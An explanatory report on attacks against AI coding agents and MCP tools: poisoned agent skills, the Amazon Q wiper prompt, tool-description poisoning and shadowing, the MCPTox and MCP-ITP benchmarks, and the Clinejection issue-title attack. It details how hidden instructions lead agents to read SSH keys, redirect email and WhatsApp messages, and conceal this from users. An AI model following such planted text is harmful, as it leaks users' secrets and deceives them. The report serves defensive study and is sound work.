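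The document claimed to describe the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned against the genuine npm package, so a careful agent following what looked like the official procedure could choose the attacker's version. The downloaded program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets, then sent them to the attacker.

The number of victims is unknown, but by 2 August the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs of the skills. Zenity Labs warns that these were not unique users and that the total combines several skills from one repository, many of which refer to one another. A person who installed all of them would be counted several times.

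As usually described, the attacker built up installs before adding the malware, but most of the 1.7 million installs probably came afterwards, from people who received the malicious version the first time. On 11 July, the day the skills became malicious, the registry's list of skills trending over 24 hours showed 46,600 installs for six of them combined. Even if they had gained that many on each of the six preceding days, the total would have been under 300,000. The clean period mattered mainly because it put the skills on the trending list, where later users could find them.

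The same attacker published two Python packages on PyPI during July. Researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, whereas the hostile skills stayed available for 22 days. This is a single case and not a controlled comparison, but the packages stole credentials in much the same way as the skills and sent them to the same address. PyPI has had years of automated scanning and help from volunteer researchers. Its scanners look for code, while the dangerous part of the skills was a paragraph of instructions in a secondary document.

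TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that somebody appeared to be reserving for later. Vercel and GitHub acted within 12 hours of the Paperclip report, but users had to delete their installed copies by hand.

### Whether a skill can change after approval

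The skills.sh campaign is consistent with Noma's view that skills are hard to replace after approval because they are static files. Zenity Labs doesn't report that copies installed before 11 July changed by themselves, so a user who installed the clean skills on 8 July and never updated them should have kept the harmless text. The attacker could change only what later visitors to the registry received.

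A skill's behaviour can change while its file stays the same if the file contains an instruction to fetch something. One of the five skills that Unit 42 found, `money-radar`, gave advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before each answer, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the agent's advice by editing the list, without updating the skill. Attackers in the first ClawHub campaigns hosted their script on text-sharing sites partly so that they could replace it without changing the published skill.

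Pinning a skill's files doesn't pin the content they fetch, as with the start-up script in the fake Privacy Filter. Noma's comparison is therefore right about the skill's own text when users update it by hand, and many skills need nothing else. Updating by hand gives no protection when the text sends the agent to a page that the publisher controls, or when somebody installs one of the ClawHub skills that posed as automatic updaters. Reviewers can at least easily check whether a skill contains an outside address, and Unit 42 recommends comparing a skill's actual network connections with those in its documentation.

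### Destructive instructions in the Amazon Q extension

Postmark's customers could have avoided the fake server by checking who published it. That check would not have helped in July 2025, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) itself distributed malicious code in its Amazon Q Developer plug-in for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that version 1.84.0 of the plug-in contained code from an attacker.

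AWS traced the problem to a GitHub token in its build system that gave more access than the build needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the plug-in's public repository, and the release process included it automatically. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person who claimed responsibility gave a compatible account to the news site 404 Media, saying they had proposed a change to the repository on 13 July and then received administrator credentials. Koi instead describes the proposal as the malicious change and asks how reviewers accepted it. If AWS is right about the token, the attacker may not have needed a reviewer's approval.

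According to Koi, the attacker altered a build script to download a replacement for one of the plug-in's files, but only when AWS built the version for customers. Builds for development and testing used the original file, so a test of the development version would have passed.

The replacement file contained very little conventional malware. It started Amazon's own command-line agent with a written instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources, as JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) also describes. The agent would have had to work out the individual commands itself, using whatever AWS accounts it found on the machine. Koi found that the code also set the agent to accept every tool and not ask for confirmation.

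Those options weaken one of the standard recommendations for agents. Help Net Security reports that Noma advises requiring a person's approval for almost everything outside a narrow set of routine actions when an agent can run arbitrary code. If any program on a machine can start the agent with approval switched off, this rule restrains only the programs that leave it on. An administrator would have to enforce the rule somewhere the calling program can't change, for example by giving the agent an account without permission to delete cloud resources.

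AWS says that the instruction never ran, because the attacker's code contained a syntax error. AWS replaced the token and released version 1.85.0 without the malicious code. Koi writes that the malicious version was available for five days, but its timeline begins with the proposal on 13 July, and SC Media dates the release to 17 July. SC Media's figure of 964,000 installs covers all versions since the plug-in first appeared. The number of people who received version 1.84.0 is unknown, but many may have received it automatically, because editors commonly update plug-ins in the background.

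### Nine of eleven registries accepted a test server

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported a test of MCP registries. The company, which sells software security products, submitted what it calls a "malicious trial balloon" to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. According to OX Security, those nine carried out no review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked the entry.

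OX's test measures what a publisher can get listed, not what users install. A new entry without downloads or recommendations might go unnoticed for months. But postmark-mcp and the Paperclip copies attracted users within days by using the name of a known product, and nothing in OX's test suggests that the nine registries would have checked whether a publisher was connected to the product it named. OX also made only one submission per site, which is too few to show that GitHub's review would stop a better disguised server.

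OX recommends installing servers only from verified directories such as GitHub's. This advice would have protected users from postmark-mcp, provided the directory listed the genuine server and they followed its link. It would not have protected them from the Amazon Q release, which AWS published through the normal channel.

### A launch command that runs even if no server starts

Most of OX's April work concerned how a host starts a local MCP server. A software library runs the command in the configuration entry and then tries to exchange MCP messages with the new process. If the process is not an MCP server, the library returns an error, but the command has already run. A command that deletes files, for example, would delete them before the library reported that the server had failed to start.

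OX Security first noticed this in GPT Researcher, a research tool that let users add their own MCP servers. OX traced the behaviour through LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, to the official MCP libraries that Anthropic had created. It found the same logic in every language version it examined.

A host has to start a program to find out whether it is an MCP server, so it can't avoid the problem by checking first. The risk depends on who writes the command. A developer who types it on their own computer could have run the same command without MCP, so the library doesn't let them do anything new. But a website that accepts a command from a visitor gives that visitor control of the website's machine.

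OX found several products in the second position and ran commands on six live services. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers in its interface, but its systems accepted a local launch command when the researchers altered their browser's request. LangFlow, another tool for building agents, required no login for the same setting, and OX found 915 copies of it open to the internet. LiteLLM also had this kind of flaw, which affected logged-in users, and its developers have fixed it.

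Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic's reply that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain and FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, gave OX similar answers. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local launch commands, but left developers responsible for checking them.

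This reply is reasonable for a coding agent that shows its user a proposed configuration change and waits for an answer, but it fits the other cases badly. The owner of a LangFlow server never gave permission to the stranger who filled in the form. OX also describes an attack on Windsurf, an AI code editor, in which text from a website led the agent to add a launch command to its own configuration file. Windsurf did not show the user the change, and the command ran at once. OX says Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI were also vulnerable, but attacks on them required some action by the user. One could fairly blame Windsurf for the missing prompt, but Anthropic's defence then depends on every host prompting the user.

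AWS took a stricter view of a comparable flaw in June 2026. Its coding assistant could run commands from a project's configuration files as soon as a user opened the project and agreed to trust it. AWS treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it, despite the user's consent (*CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, 2026). Many people would not understand trusting a project as permission to run its commands immediately.

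OX argued that the official libraries should change because one fix there would reach every product built on them, whereas thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger. It proposed that the libraries let users choose only from a fixed list of commands written by the developer, unless the developer sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. It also suggested restricting launches to commands declared in a manifest.

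The fixed list is the strongest of these proposals, but OX's tests show how carefully developers would have to write it. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already allowed only certain commands. The researchers got past this restriction with `npx`, which was on the list and has an option to run any other command. A useful list must fix the arguments as well as the program. The option with the warning in its name would at least make developers notice the risk, though many would probably turn it on to get their product working. Neither measure would have affected postmark-mcp, since a user who wanted that server would have chosen it from the list, and the command to launch it was ordinary.

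OX's claims about scale also need care. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* repeats its figures of more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The first figure only counts reachable servers, and the second is an upper limit. The 150 million downloads include those by developers who use the libraries with a command they wrote themselves. The six services and more than ten listed vulnerabilities are firmer evidence, because OX demonstrated a way to run commands in each. OX's products now detect this pattern in customers' code, so the company benefits if people regard the pattern as a flaw in the whole protocol.

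### The study of 542,207 components

OX published a broader survey in November 2026, called *Plug and Pray*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October, drawn from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. The headline figures describe only the components that OX flagged as suspicious:

| Sign found | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
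|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

These percentages, including the 22% for hostile text, are shares of the MCP servers OX flagged, so they don't show the risk of choosing a bad server. The article doesn't say how many servers OX flagged or how many of the half million components were servers and skills. At most 38% of the flagged servers showed either of the two signs, so OX must have flagged most of them for some other reason.

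Within those limits, the comparison supports OX's main claim that attackers don't need code in these registries. The zero for skills is less surprising than it looks, because copying a folder of instructions doesn't normally run anything. A ClawHavoc skill would score zero on this measure and still lead its user to install a password stealer. OX also found that 44% of the skills contained instructions to send data out. Some legitimate skills have to do that, such as one that posts messages, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how OX separated legitimate skills from malicious ones.

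OX could identify an owner of the source code for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of servers ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, but the article doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all servers or only the flagged ones. OX reported that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, which makes sense only as a share of the malicious servers.

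If so, OX saw at most 18% of the malicious servers change from clean to malicious, as postmark-mcp did. Pinning an early version could have helped users of those servers. Users of the rest could protect themselves only by recognising the server as malicious before installing it. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the first version OX observed was not always the first one published. For example, a company that began watching postmark-mcp on 17 September 2025 might have recorded it as malicious from the start.

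When an MCP server runs on the publisher's own machines, users never receive its code, so they may not be able to tell when the code changes. A client can save the list of tools each day and look for differences, but if an email server started keeping copies of messages, its list of tools would stay the same.

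## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

The malicious part of postmark-mcp was an extra line of code, and the tool's description stayed accurate. An attacker can also leave the code harmless and put instructions to the model in the description. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 and called it tool poisoning. The instructions can also go in a tool's name or parameter definitions, but the description has the most room. The current MCP specification recommends names of at most 128 characters, without spaces, and sets no such limit on descriptions.

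### An addition tool that asked for private files

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an MCP server with a tool that adds two numbers and also takes a text parameter called `sidenote`. The tool's description begins with an ordinary sentence about addition, then claims that the tool will fail unless the model first reads two files on the user's computer and passes their contents as `sidenote`. One is Cursor's MCP configuration, which often holds credentials for other servers, and the other is the user's private SSH key. The description also tells the model to discuss the mathematics without mentioning the files.

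The researchers connected this server to Cursor. The agent read the files, copied their contents into the argument and called the tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window showed only a short summary with the tool's name, and even the expanded view left out the SSH key. The tool's code simply added the two numbers and returned the sum, so the user got a correct answer.

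A local server runs with the user's permissions, so a malicious one could read the SSH key without involving the model. A poisoned description is more useful to the attacker when the server's own code can't reach the data, for instance when it runs on a remote machine or in a container. A poisoned description may also get past a reviewer who reads the code but not the descriptions. The only oddity in the addition tool's code was a parameter that the function never used.

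### Redirecting another server's tool

A description can also change how the agent uses a tool from a different server, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and to a malicious one that offered the addition tool with a new description. Under that description, all email had to go to an address belonging to the attacker, supposedly for technical reasons, with the real recipient named in the body. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the message to the attacker and did not mention the change.

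The attack didn't require the agent to call the malicious tool. It was enough for the tool's description to be in the model's context alongside that of the email tool. The email server received a normal request from an agent with permission to send mail and had no reason to reject it. Willison describes such cases as confused deputy attacks, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

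Running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have helped, because its code was harmless. Sandboxing the whole agent would protect files outside the sandbox, but the agent would still have access to the user's email account.

### Why approving a name does not approve the text

The WhatsApp demonstration, which Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes, combined shadowing with a change after approval. The user had connected the agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a malicious server whose only tool offered a fact of the day. The attack then went as follows:

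1. On its first launch, the malicious server supplied a harmless description. The user could read it and approve the tool.
2. On its second launch, the server supplied a different description under the same tool name. The host had already approved that name and did not ask again.
3. The new description claimed that WhatsApp messages had to go through a proxy number, which was the attacker's, and had to include the user's recent messages.
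4. The user asked the agent to send a message. The model called the genuine WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and the copied messages.

In step 2, the host compared a name with its list of approved names and found a match. But the model now received a different description from the one the user had read before approving the tool. Some hosts at the time showed the description at installation but did not tell users when it changed.

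The user still had to confirm the message in step 4. The confirmation window belonged to the WhatsApp tool, which the user trusted, and the message appeared to contain only the word "Hi". A long run of spaces had pushed the stolen text past the right edge of the window, and Cursor's interface hid the scrollbar. The window showed the recipient only as a phone number, and few people know their contacts' numbers by heart.

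Invariant Labs says this method can steal a user's entire message history, but only if the history is already in the model's context. In the demonstration, an earlier request to list the user's chats had loaded the stolen messages into the context. Messages the agent had never loaded would have stayed private unless the hidden text also told it to fetch them.

A hostile description can also stay dormant until a trigger appears, without its text ever changing. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that tells the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The trigger could also be text that looks like an access key, so the attacker receives only valuable conversations. Asking for approval again after a change would not stop this attack, because the user approved the hostile text at the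 start.

### The same mistake in Cursor's configuration

Cursor made a similar mistake with the commands that launch MCP servers. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor asked the user to approve each server in a project's configuration file only once, and recorded the server's name but not the command or its arguments.

Researchers at Check Point added an entry with a harmless command to a shared project. After a colleague approved it, they kept the name but replaced the command with one that opened a reverse shell. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and did so again each time the colleague opened the project. The code did the harm without a language model having to read anything, but the cause was the same as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

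An attacker would have needed write access to the shared project or to files on the victim's machine. *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. Tenable, another security company, rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10 and says that nobody exploited it before the disclosure.

Check Point reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now made Cursor ask for approval again.

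This fixes the flaw in the configuration file but does not protect against changes to tool descriptions. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server could return new descriptions without any change to its launch command. A host would have to check the descriptions separately, for example by storing a hash of each one and asking for approval again when the hash changes.

### MCPTox, a test on real servers' tools

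The demonstrations show that the attack can work on Cursor, but not how readily different models follow hidden instructions. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *MCPTox*, using the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, which offered 353 tools. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's list, gave the model the whole list in its system prompt, and sent an innocent user request. Language models drafted the poisoned descriptions, and the researchers checked by hand that the server's genuine tools could perform the harmful action.

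| How the hidden instruction works | Example | Test cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request calls for the poisoned tool, and the model uses a different tool instead | A clock tool has the model read an SSH key before giving the time | 224 | 36.7% |
| The user's request calls for a genuine tool, and the model first does something else | A "security check" has the model read an SSH key before any work on files | 548 | 26.7% |
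| The model uses the right tool with an altered argument | Every email goes to the attacker's address | 725 | 46.7% |

These cases add up to 1,497, though the study gives its total as 1,348. The researchers tested 20 settings, counting a model twice if they ran it with reasoning both on and off. The success rate averaged 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

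Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. In most failed attacks, the model did what the user had asked and showed no sign of having noticed the hidden instruction.

The effect of the wording varied by model. Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with a conspicuous "IMPORTANT" label like the one Invariant Labs had used, and average attack success rose by only 2.0 percentage points. The label backfired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where success fell from 47.7% to 6.4% in the cases that altered an argument.

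### What counts as a success

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model produced a call to a genuine tool that would carry out the hidden instruction. The procedure they describe records that call but doesn't run the tool, so a success does not mean that a file was read or an email sent. There was also no user who could refuse the call and no host that could block it.

Even a completed call would not always have given the attacker anything. In the "security check" example, the model reads the SSH key into its context, but another step would have to send the key out. Redirecting an email, the type of attack with the highest success rate in the table, was among the most directly harmful because the attacker would receive the email's contents as soon as the call ran.

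The definition makes the success rate too low in one respect. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, the researchers counted the attack as a failure because the call would have been easier to notice. This happened in 18.9% of the failed attacks, though a user would hardly consider it a successful defence. The researchers also excluded invalid outputs from the calculation, so the percentages cover only cases in which a model produced a usable answer.

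Together, the rates are a reasonable measure of how often these models would attempt the planned action. They don't predict how often users of a particular application would suffer a loss, because that depends on what the application allows and what it shows the user before a tool call.

### Descriptions that a program improved automatically

People helped design the MCPTox descriptions and did not tune them against a particular model or scanner. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the design for the 548 cases in which the user's request requires a genuine tool. They call this implicit tool poisoning because the attack is meant to work without the agent ever calling the poisoned tool.

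Their program used three language models. One wrote several versions of a tool description, another tried them on sample requests, and a third judged whether the descriptions looked malicious. The first model then used the results to revise the best version, for up to three rounds. The program did not need access to the victim's model or actual requests. It tuned the descriptions on Qwen3-32b, and the researchers then tested them in 12 settings with models from several companies.

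The highest success rate was 84.2%, for GPT-3.5-turbo. This figure needs care, because the two studies disagree about how vulnerable that model was to the original, handwritten descriptions:

| Model | Handwritten, as MCPTox reported | Handwritten, as MCP-ITP reported | Automatically improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.2% | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | 56.7% | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 78.4% |
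| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 42.4% | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 47.2% | 46.0% | 47.6% |

The two studies roughly agree on most models, but their figures for GPT-3.5-turbo differ by a factor of 40, even though the studies used the same kind of test case and share two authors. OpenAI may have changed the model behind the name, or the researchers may have processed its answers differently. Either way, the 82.9% for o1-mini is safer to quote than the 84.2%.

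Automatic improvement helped the attacker against most of the models, with gains of more than ten percentage points in eight of the 12 settings. Results for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-flash hardly changed, and since Li and colleagues ran each setting only once, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

### Whether better models are easier to fool

Both studies conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible. Wang and colleagues explain, much as the study of altered chat templates does, that better models follow instructions more reliably, including an attacker's. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3, because the researchers could switch its reasoning on and off. In MCPTox, reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points across all four sizes of the model.

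Size gives a less tidy result:

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 8b | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| 14b | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| 32b | 58.5% | 23.7% |
| 235b | 50.6% | 17.2% |

Wang and colleagues cite the rise from the 8b model to the 32b model, but the 14b model resisted the attack better than the 8b model, and the largest model resisted it better than the 32b model. Comparisons between companies don't fit the rule either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the test, had a rate of 34.3%, while Phi-4, a small open model, had 70.2%. This evidence doesn't justify choosing a weaker model for safety. Weak models often escaped the attack because they overlooked the hidden instruction, and a model that overlooks instructions will also make mistakes in legitimate work.

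There is little evidence on models from 2026. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied tools that web pages offer to an agent in the browser, and compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with older models from the same companies. Five of its attacks relied on the wording of a tool's description. Their average success rate, with each attack tested on four tasks, fell from 53% with GPT-4o to 37% with GPT-5.4, and from 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 18% with Claude Opus 4.6.

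The improvement was uneven. One attack that worked 25% of the time on the older Claude model never worked on the newer one, while another rose from 30% to 50%. Two other attacks, which relied on the malicious tool's presence in the list rather than on persuasive wording, succeeded every time with both the old and the new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The study concludes that newer models alone are unlikely to prevent attacks of this kind.

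These rates can't be compared with MCPTox's, because here an attack succeeded when the agent called the malicious tool, which MCPTox would have counted as a failure. But they are evidence against a general rule that better models are easier to fool. Developers can apparently train models to resist some hostile descriptions, though attacks still succeed far too often for it to be safe to connect an agent to an unknown server.

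### Instructions in results and error messages

Hostile text can also arrive after installation, in what a tool returns. Two days after its original WhatsApp post, Invariant Labs added an experiment in which the user had installed no malicious server. The attacker, who needed only the user's phone number, sent a WhatsApp message containing instructions much like those in the poisoned description. The agent read the message when listing the user's chats, then leaked the user's contacts in the next message it sent.

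The instructions from the poisoned description did not work until the researchers began the message with punctuation and field names that imitated the end of a chat record, so that the rest no longer looked like part of someone's message. They compare this with attacks on databases in which the attacker closes one piece of data early and adds a command. The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, and a server can mark such punctuation as part of the message, but a language model may still treat the text as something other than part of the message.

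The researchers found it slightly harder to attack through tool results than through a poisoned description. They suggest this is because developers train models to give tool results less authority, and because results are less prominent in the context. Wang and colleagues think results are more prominent, because they are the newest text the model has received. They took hostile instructions written for tool results, from an older benchmark called InjecAgent, and put them in tool descriptions. These attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8b with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for the descriptions written for MCPTox.

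Neither experiment settles whether injected instructions are more effective in tool descriptions or in tool results, because each moved text out of the place it was written for. An instruction in a result can order an action directly, since the model is about to decide what to do next. A description is in the context from the start, so an instruction there also needs to specify when it applies, which the InjecAgent texts did not do.

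A result can also lead to a leak through a service that the user thinks of as private. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a flaw in a server that Anthropic released for the messaging service Slack but no longer maintains. The user asks the agent to analyse a document that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, puts private information in a web address and posts the link to Slack. When Slack visits the link to produce a preview, it sends the information to the attacker's website. Restricting the agent to one private channel would not prevent this, because Slack would still visit the link.

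Error messages deserve the same suspicion. In the specification's example, a travel tool rejects a departure date in the past and gives the current date so that the model can try again. A hostile server could likewise claim that a call failed because the model left out the contents of some file, so that the model sends them on the next try.

Nobody can review a stranger's message or an error message when installing the server, because the text doesn't exist yet.

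### What the specification requires

The Model Context Protocol specification uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations. Its current rules on tools include these:

| Subject | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tool annotations | Clients treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server | MUST |
| Tool list | Applications make clear which tools the model can use | SHOULD |
| Tool calls | A person can refuse any call, and clients ask for confirmation of sensitive ones | SHOULD |
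| Arguments | Clients show them to the user before the call | SHOULD |
| Changed tool list | Servers notify clients that have asked for notices | SHOULD |
| Tool outputs | Servers sanitise them | MUST |

The requirement about annotations does not cover most tool poisoning. Annotations are labels, separate from the description, that a server can use to mark a tool as, for instance, one that only reads data or never deletes anything. A false label could lead a client to skip a confirmation. But Invariant Labs hid its instructions in the description, which goes to the model whether or not the client trusts the labels.

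The consent rules also apply more to tool calls than to the text of tool descriptions. The March 2025 version of the MCP specification, which Glama (2025) reproduces, said that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. The current page on tools only recommends human control. Even the stricter wording would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the user consented to a call to the genuine WhatsApp tool and the agent never called the malicious one.

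An application can make clear which tools are available by listing their names, without showing what the model reads about them. The rules on changed lists cover how a client learns of a change and fetches the new list, but they don't require it to ask the user for approval again. A host that remembered only the names of approved tools, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, could therefore still follow these rules.

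Most clients trust a server because it has been installed, according to the Model Context Protocol project's March 2026 post on annotations. The post also says that no client shows annotations in its approval prompts. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open at the time, including one that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together on marking trust and sensitive data. The project's working group on annotations still lists that proposal as a draft and has not decided whether tool results should carry labels too.

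A client could use labels on results to detect when a stranger's message has tainted the session. Labels would do little against a dishonest server, which would label its own hostile text as safe. The post acknowledges this limit and advises clients to base their safety guarantees on controls such as network rules and sandboxes.

### Showing the full text

Invariant Labs recommends showing users the whole tool description and marking the parts that normally only the model would see. This would have exposed the addition tool, whose hidden text plainly referred to private files. It also makes hosts accountable for designs that show the model more than the person approving the tool.

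It works less well as a routine check, because a user with several servers may have dozens of descriptions to read, most of them technical, and would have to reread them after each change. The screen can also mislead the user, as the hidden scrollbar did. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines descriptions containing characters that an approval screen doesn't display but the model still receives. A host that shows descriptions should make invisible characters visible or reject them, and wrap long lines.

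Showing the full arguments of a call is often more useful than showing the tool's description, because the arguments are shorter and relate to something the user has just asked for. A user emailing a colleague can recognise a wrong address more easily than a suspicious sentence in an addition tool's description. But the user has to know the right value and still be paying attention after many harmless requests. According to the March post, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes.

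### Scanners, and text that a model has to follow

A scanner can read every description each time the host fetches the list, which no user will do. Some scanners look for signs of an attack. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), a secure client should detect suspicious file paths in a description, then block access to the file or ask the user's permission. This check would catch the addition tool but miss the WhatsApp description, which contained no file path.

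Other scanners use a language model to judge what the text means. Li and colleagues tested two detection methods on their improved descriptions. With o1-mini as the judge, Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the handwritten descriptions but only 1.0% of the improved ones. A method called Oracle flagged 77.4% of the handwritten descriptions and 31.4% of the improved ones. The attacking program had been tuned against a smaller model, Qwen3-8b, so the evasion carried over to other judges. Stronger judges caught more of the descriptions, which Li and colleagues name as a limit of their attack.

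Scanners are still useful despite these results, since many attackers will not bother to optimise their text. But a clean scan is weak evidence that a server from an unknown publisher is safe, because an attacker can run a public scanner and revise the description until it passes. Invariant Labs released its own scanner, MCP-Scan, alongside the WhatsApp post, so it has an interest in advising people to buy or use such tools.

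A deeper difficulty is that legitimate descriptions also contain instructions. Wang and colleagues propose removing suspicious commands from the text before the model receives it, but the model needs to follow a description's instructions to use the tool properly. In the specification's example of a shopping service, the model has to create a basket with one tool, then pass the basket's identifier to another tool that adds an item. The specification also advises putting the basket's expiry time in the description so that the model can account for it. A poisoned description that requires a "compliance check" before a file operation has the same form as this legitimate guidance.

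Which server a rule affects is a better sign of an attack than the rule's tone. There are good reasons for a shop's tool description to explain the order in which to use the shop's own tools, but none for an addition tool's description to control where another server's email goes. A host could flag any description that names a tool from a different server. This check would have caught both of Invariant Labs' shadowing attacks. It would miss a rule about "any file operation", which names no tool, and would wrongly flag descriptions that compare a tool with a well-known alternative.

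Wang and colleagues also suggest checking each proposed tool call against what the user asked for. If the user typed an email address and the call contains a different one, an ordinary program can detect the mismatch without interpreting any tool description. The check is harder when the user writes "send this to my accountant", because the agent has to look up the address, and the result may be untrusted.

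Removing tools that a task doesn't need avoids some of these judgements. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on, according to the Model Context Protocol post. In that mode, a poisoned description can't make the agent alter a repository through GitHub's server. The agent can still read private code, so the user also has to consider whether any other connected tool could send it out.

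## Untrusted text that led an agent to install or publish software

In Invariant Labs' demonstrations, a poisoned description harmed the person using the agent. The harm can spread much further when hostile text makes an agent install a program on a machine that also builds software for other people. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent, to npm, in an attack that probably began with the title of a GitHub issue.

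### A bot that read strangers' issues

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project to report a bug or ask for a feature. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an automated workflow that started Anthropic's Claude whenever somebody opened an issue. The agent was supposed to analyse the issue and write a first reply. It received the issue's title as part of its prompt and could run shell commands.

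The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how an attacker could turn this into control of Cline's releases:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a supposed helper package before it continues.
2. The agent runs the installation. npm executes a script from the package during this step, so the model never gets a chance to read the script first.
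3. The script fills the project's build cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later builds. Above 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest, and the script puts altered files in their place.
4. That night, the workflow that publishes Cline's preview version loads the altered files. They run the attacker's code, which copies the publishing credentials.

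The address of the helper package could look like Cline's own, because GitHub lets people reach a commit in a fork (another user's copy of a project) through the original repository's name. An address made up of Cline's real repository name and a full commit hash can therefore deliver a stranger's code, and the hash, which specifies the exact code, doesn't show who wrote it.

Cline had limited the bot's GitHub token, which could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. But the bot could also write to the cache, a permission the maintainers had not listed anywhere. This was dangerous because all workflows on a project's main branch share one cache, including those that don't use it, so a bot that answered bug reports could write files that the release process would later load.

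The release process reused a cache entry only if its key, computed from the lock file, matched exactly. But the key identified only the dependencies that the build required, so an attacker could store any files under it. Checking a hash of the stored files would have exposed the swap.

The stolen credentials were for preview versions, but they could also publish to all users. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and npm ties it to the package. Cline used the same publisher and the same package for preview and regular releases.

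### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the beginning of this chain, in his own copy of the repository, and the agent ran the installation every time. He reported the flaw to Cline privately on 1 January 2026 and sent three more messages over the next five weeks, but got no useful answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

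Someone else had already used the idea. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered an issue from 28 January. It was opened by an account called `glthub-actions`, spelled with a lower-case L in place of the first i. The issue's title contained an instruction much like those in Khan's tests, and Khan confirmed that his test repository had been public. Five minutes after opening the issue, the account closed it and changed the title to "user error".

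Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after Khan's disclosure, which is when the unauthorised release happened. The bot no longer existed by then, so if the attacker used it to steal the token, the theft must have happened earlier.

| Step | Khan's tests | Evidence from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A title makes the agent install a package | Worked every time, in a copy of the project | The recovered issue of 28 January |
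| Altered files enter the build cache | Not tried on Cline | Odd failures in the preview builds from 31 January to 3 February |
| The preview build gives up the credentials | Not tried | An anonymous email to Khan on 10 February, claiming to have them |
| A stolen token publishes a release | Not tried | Cline confirms it |

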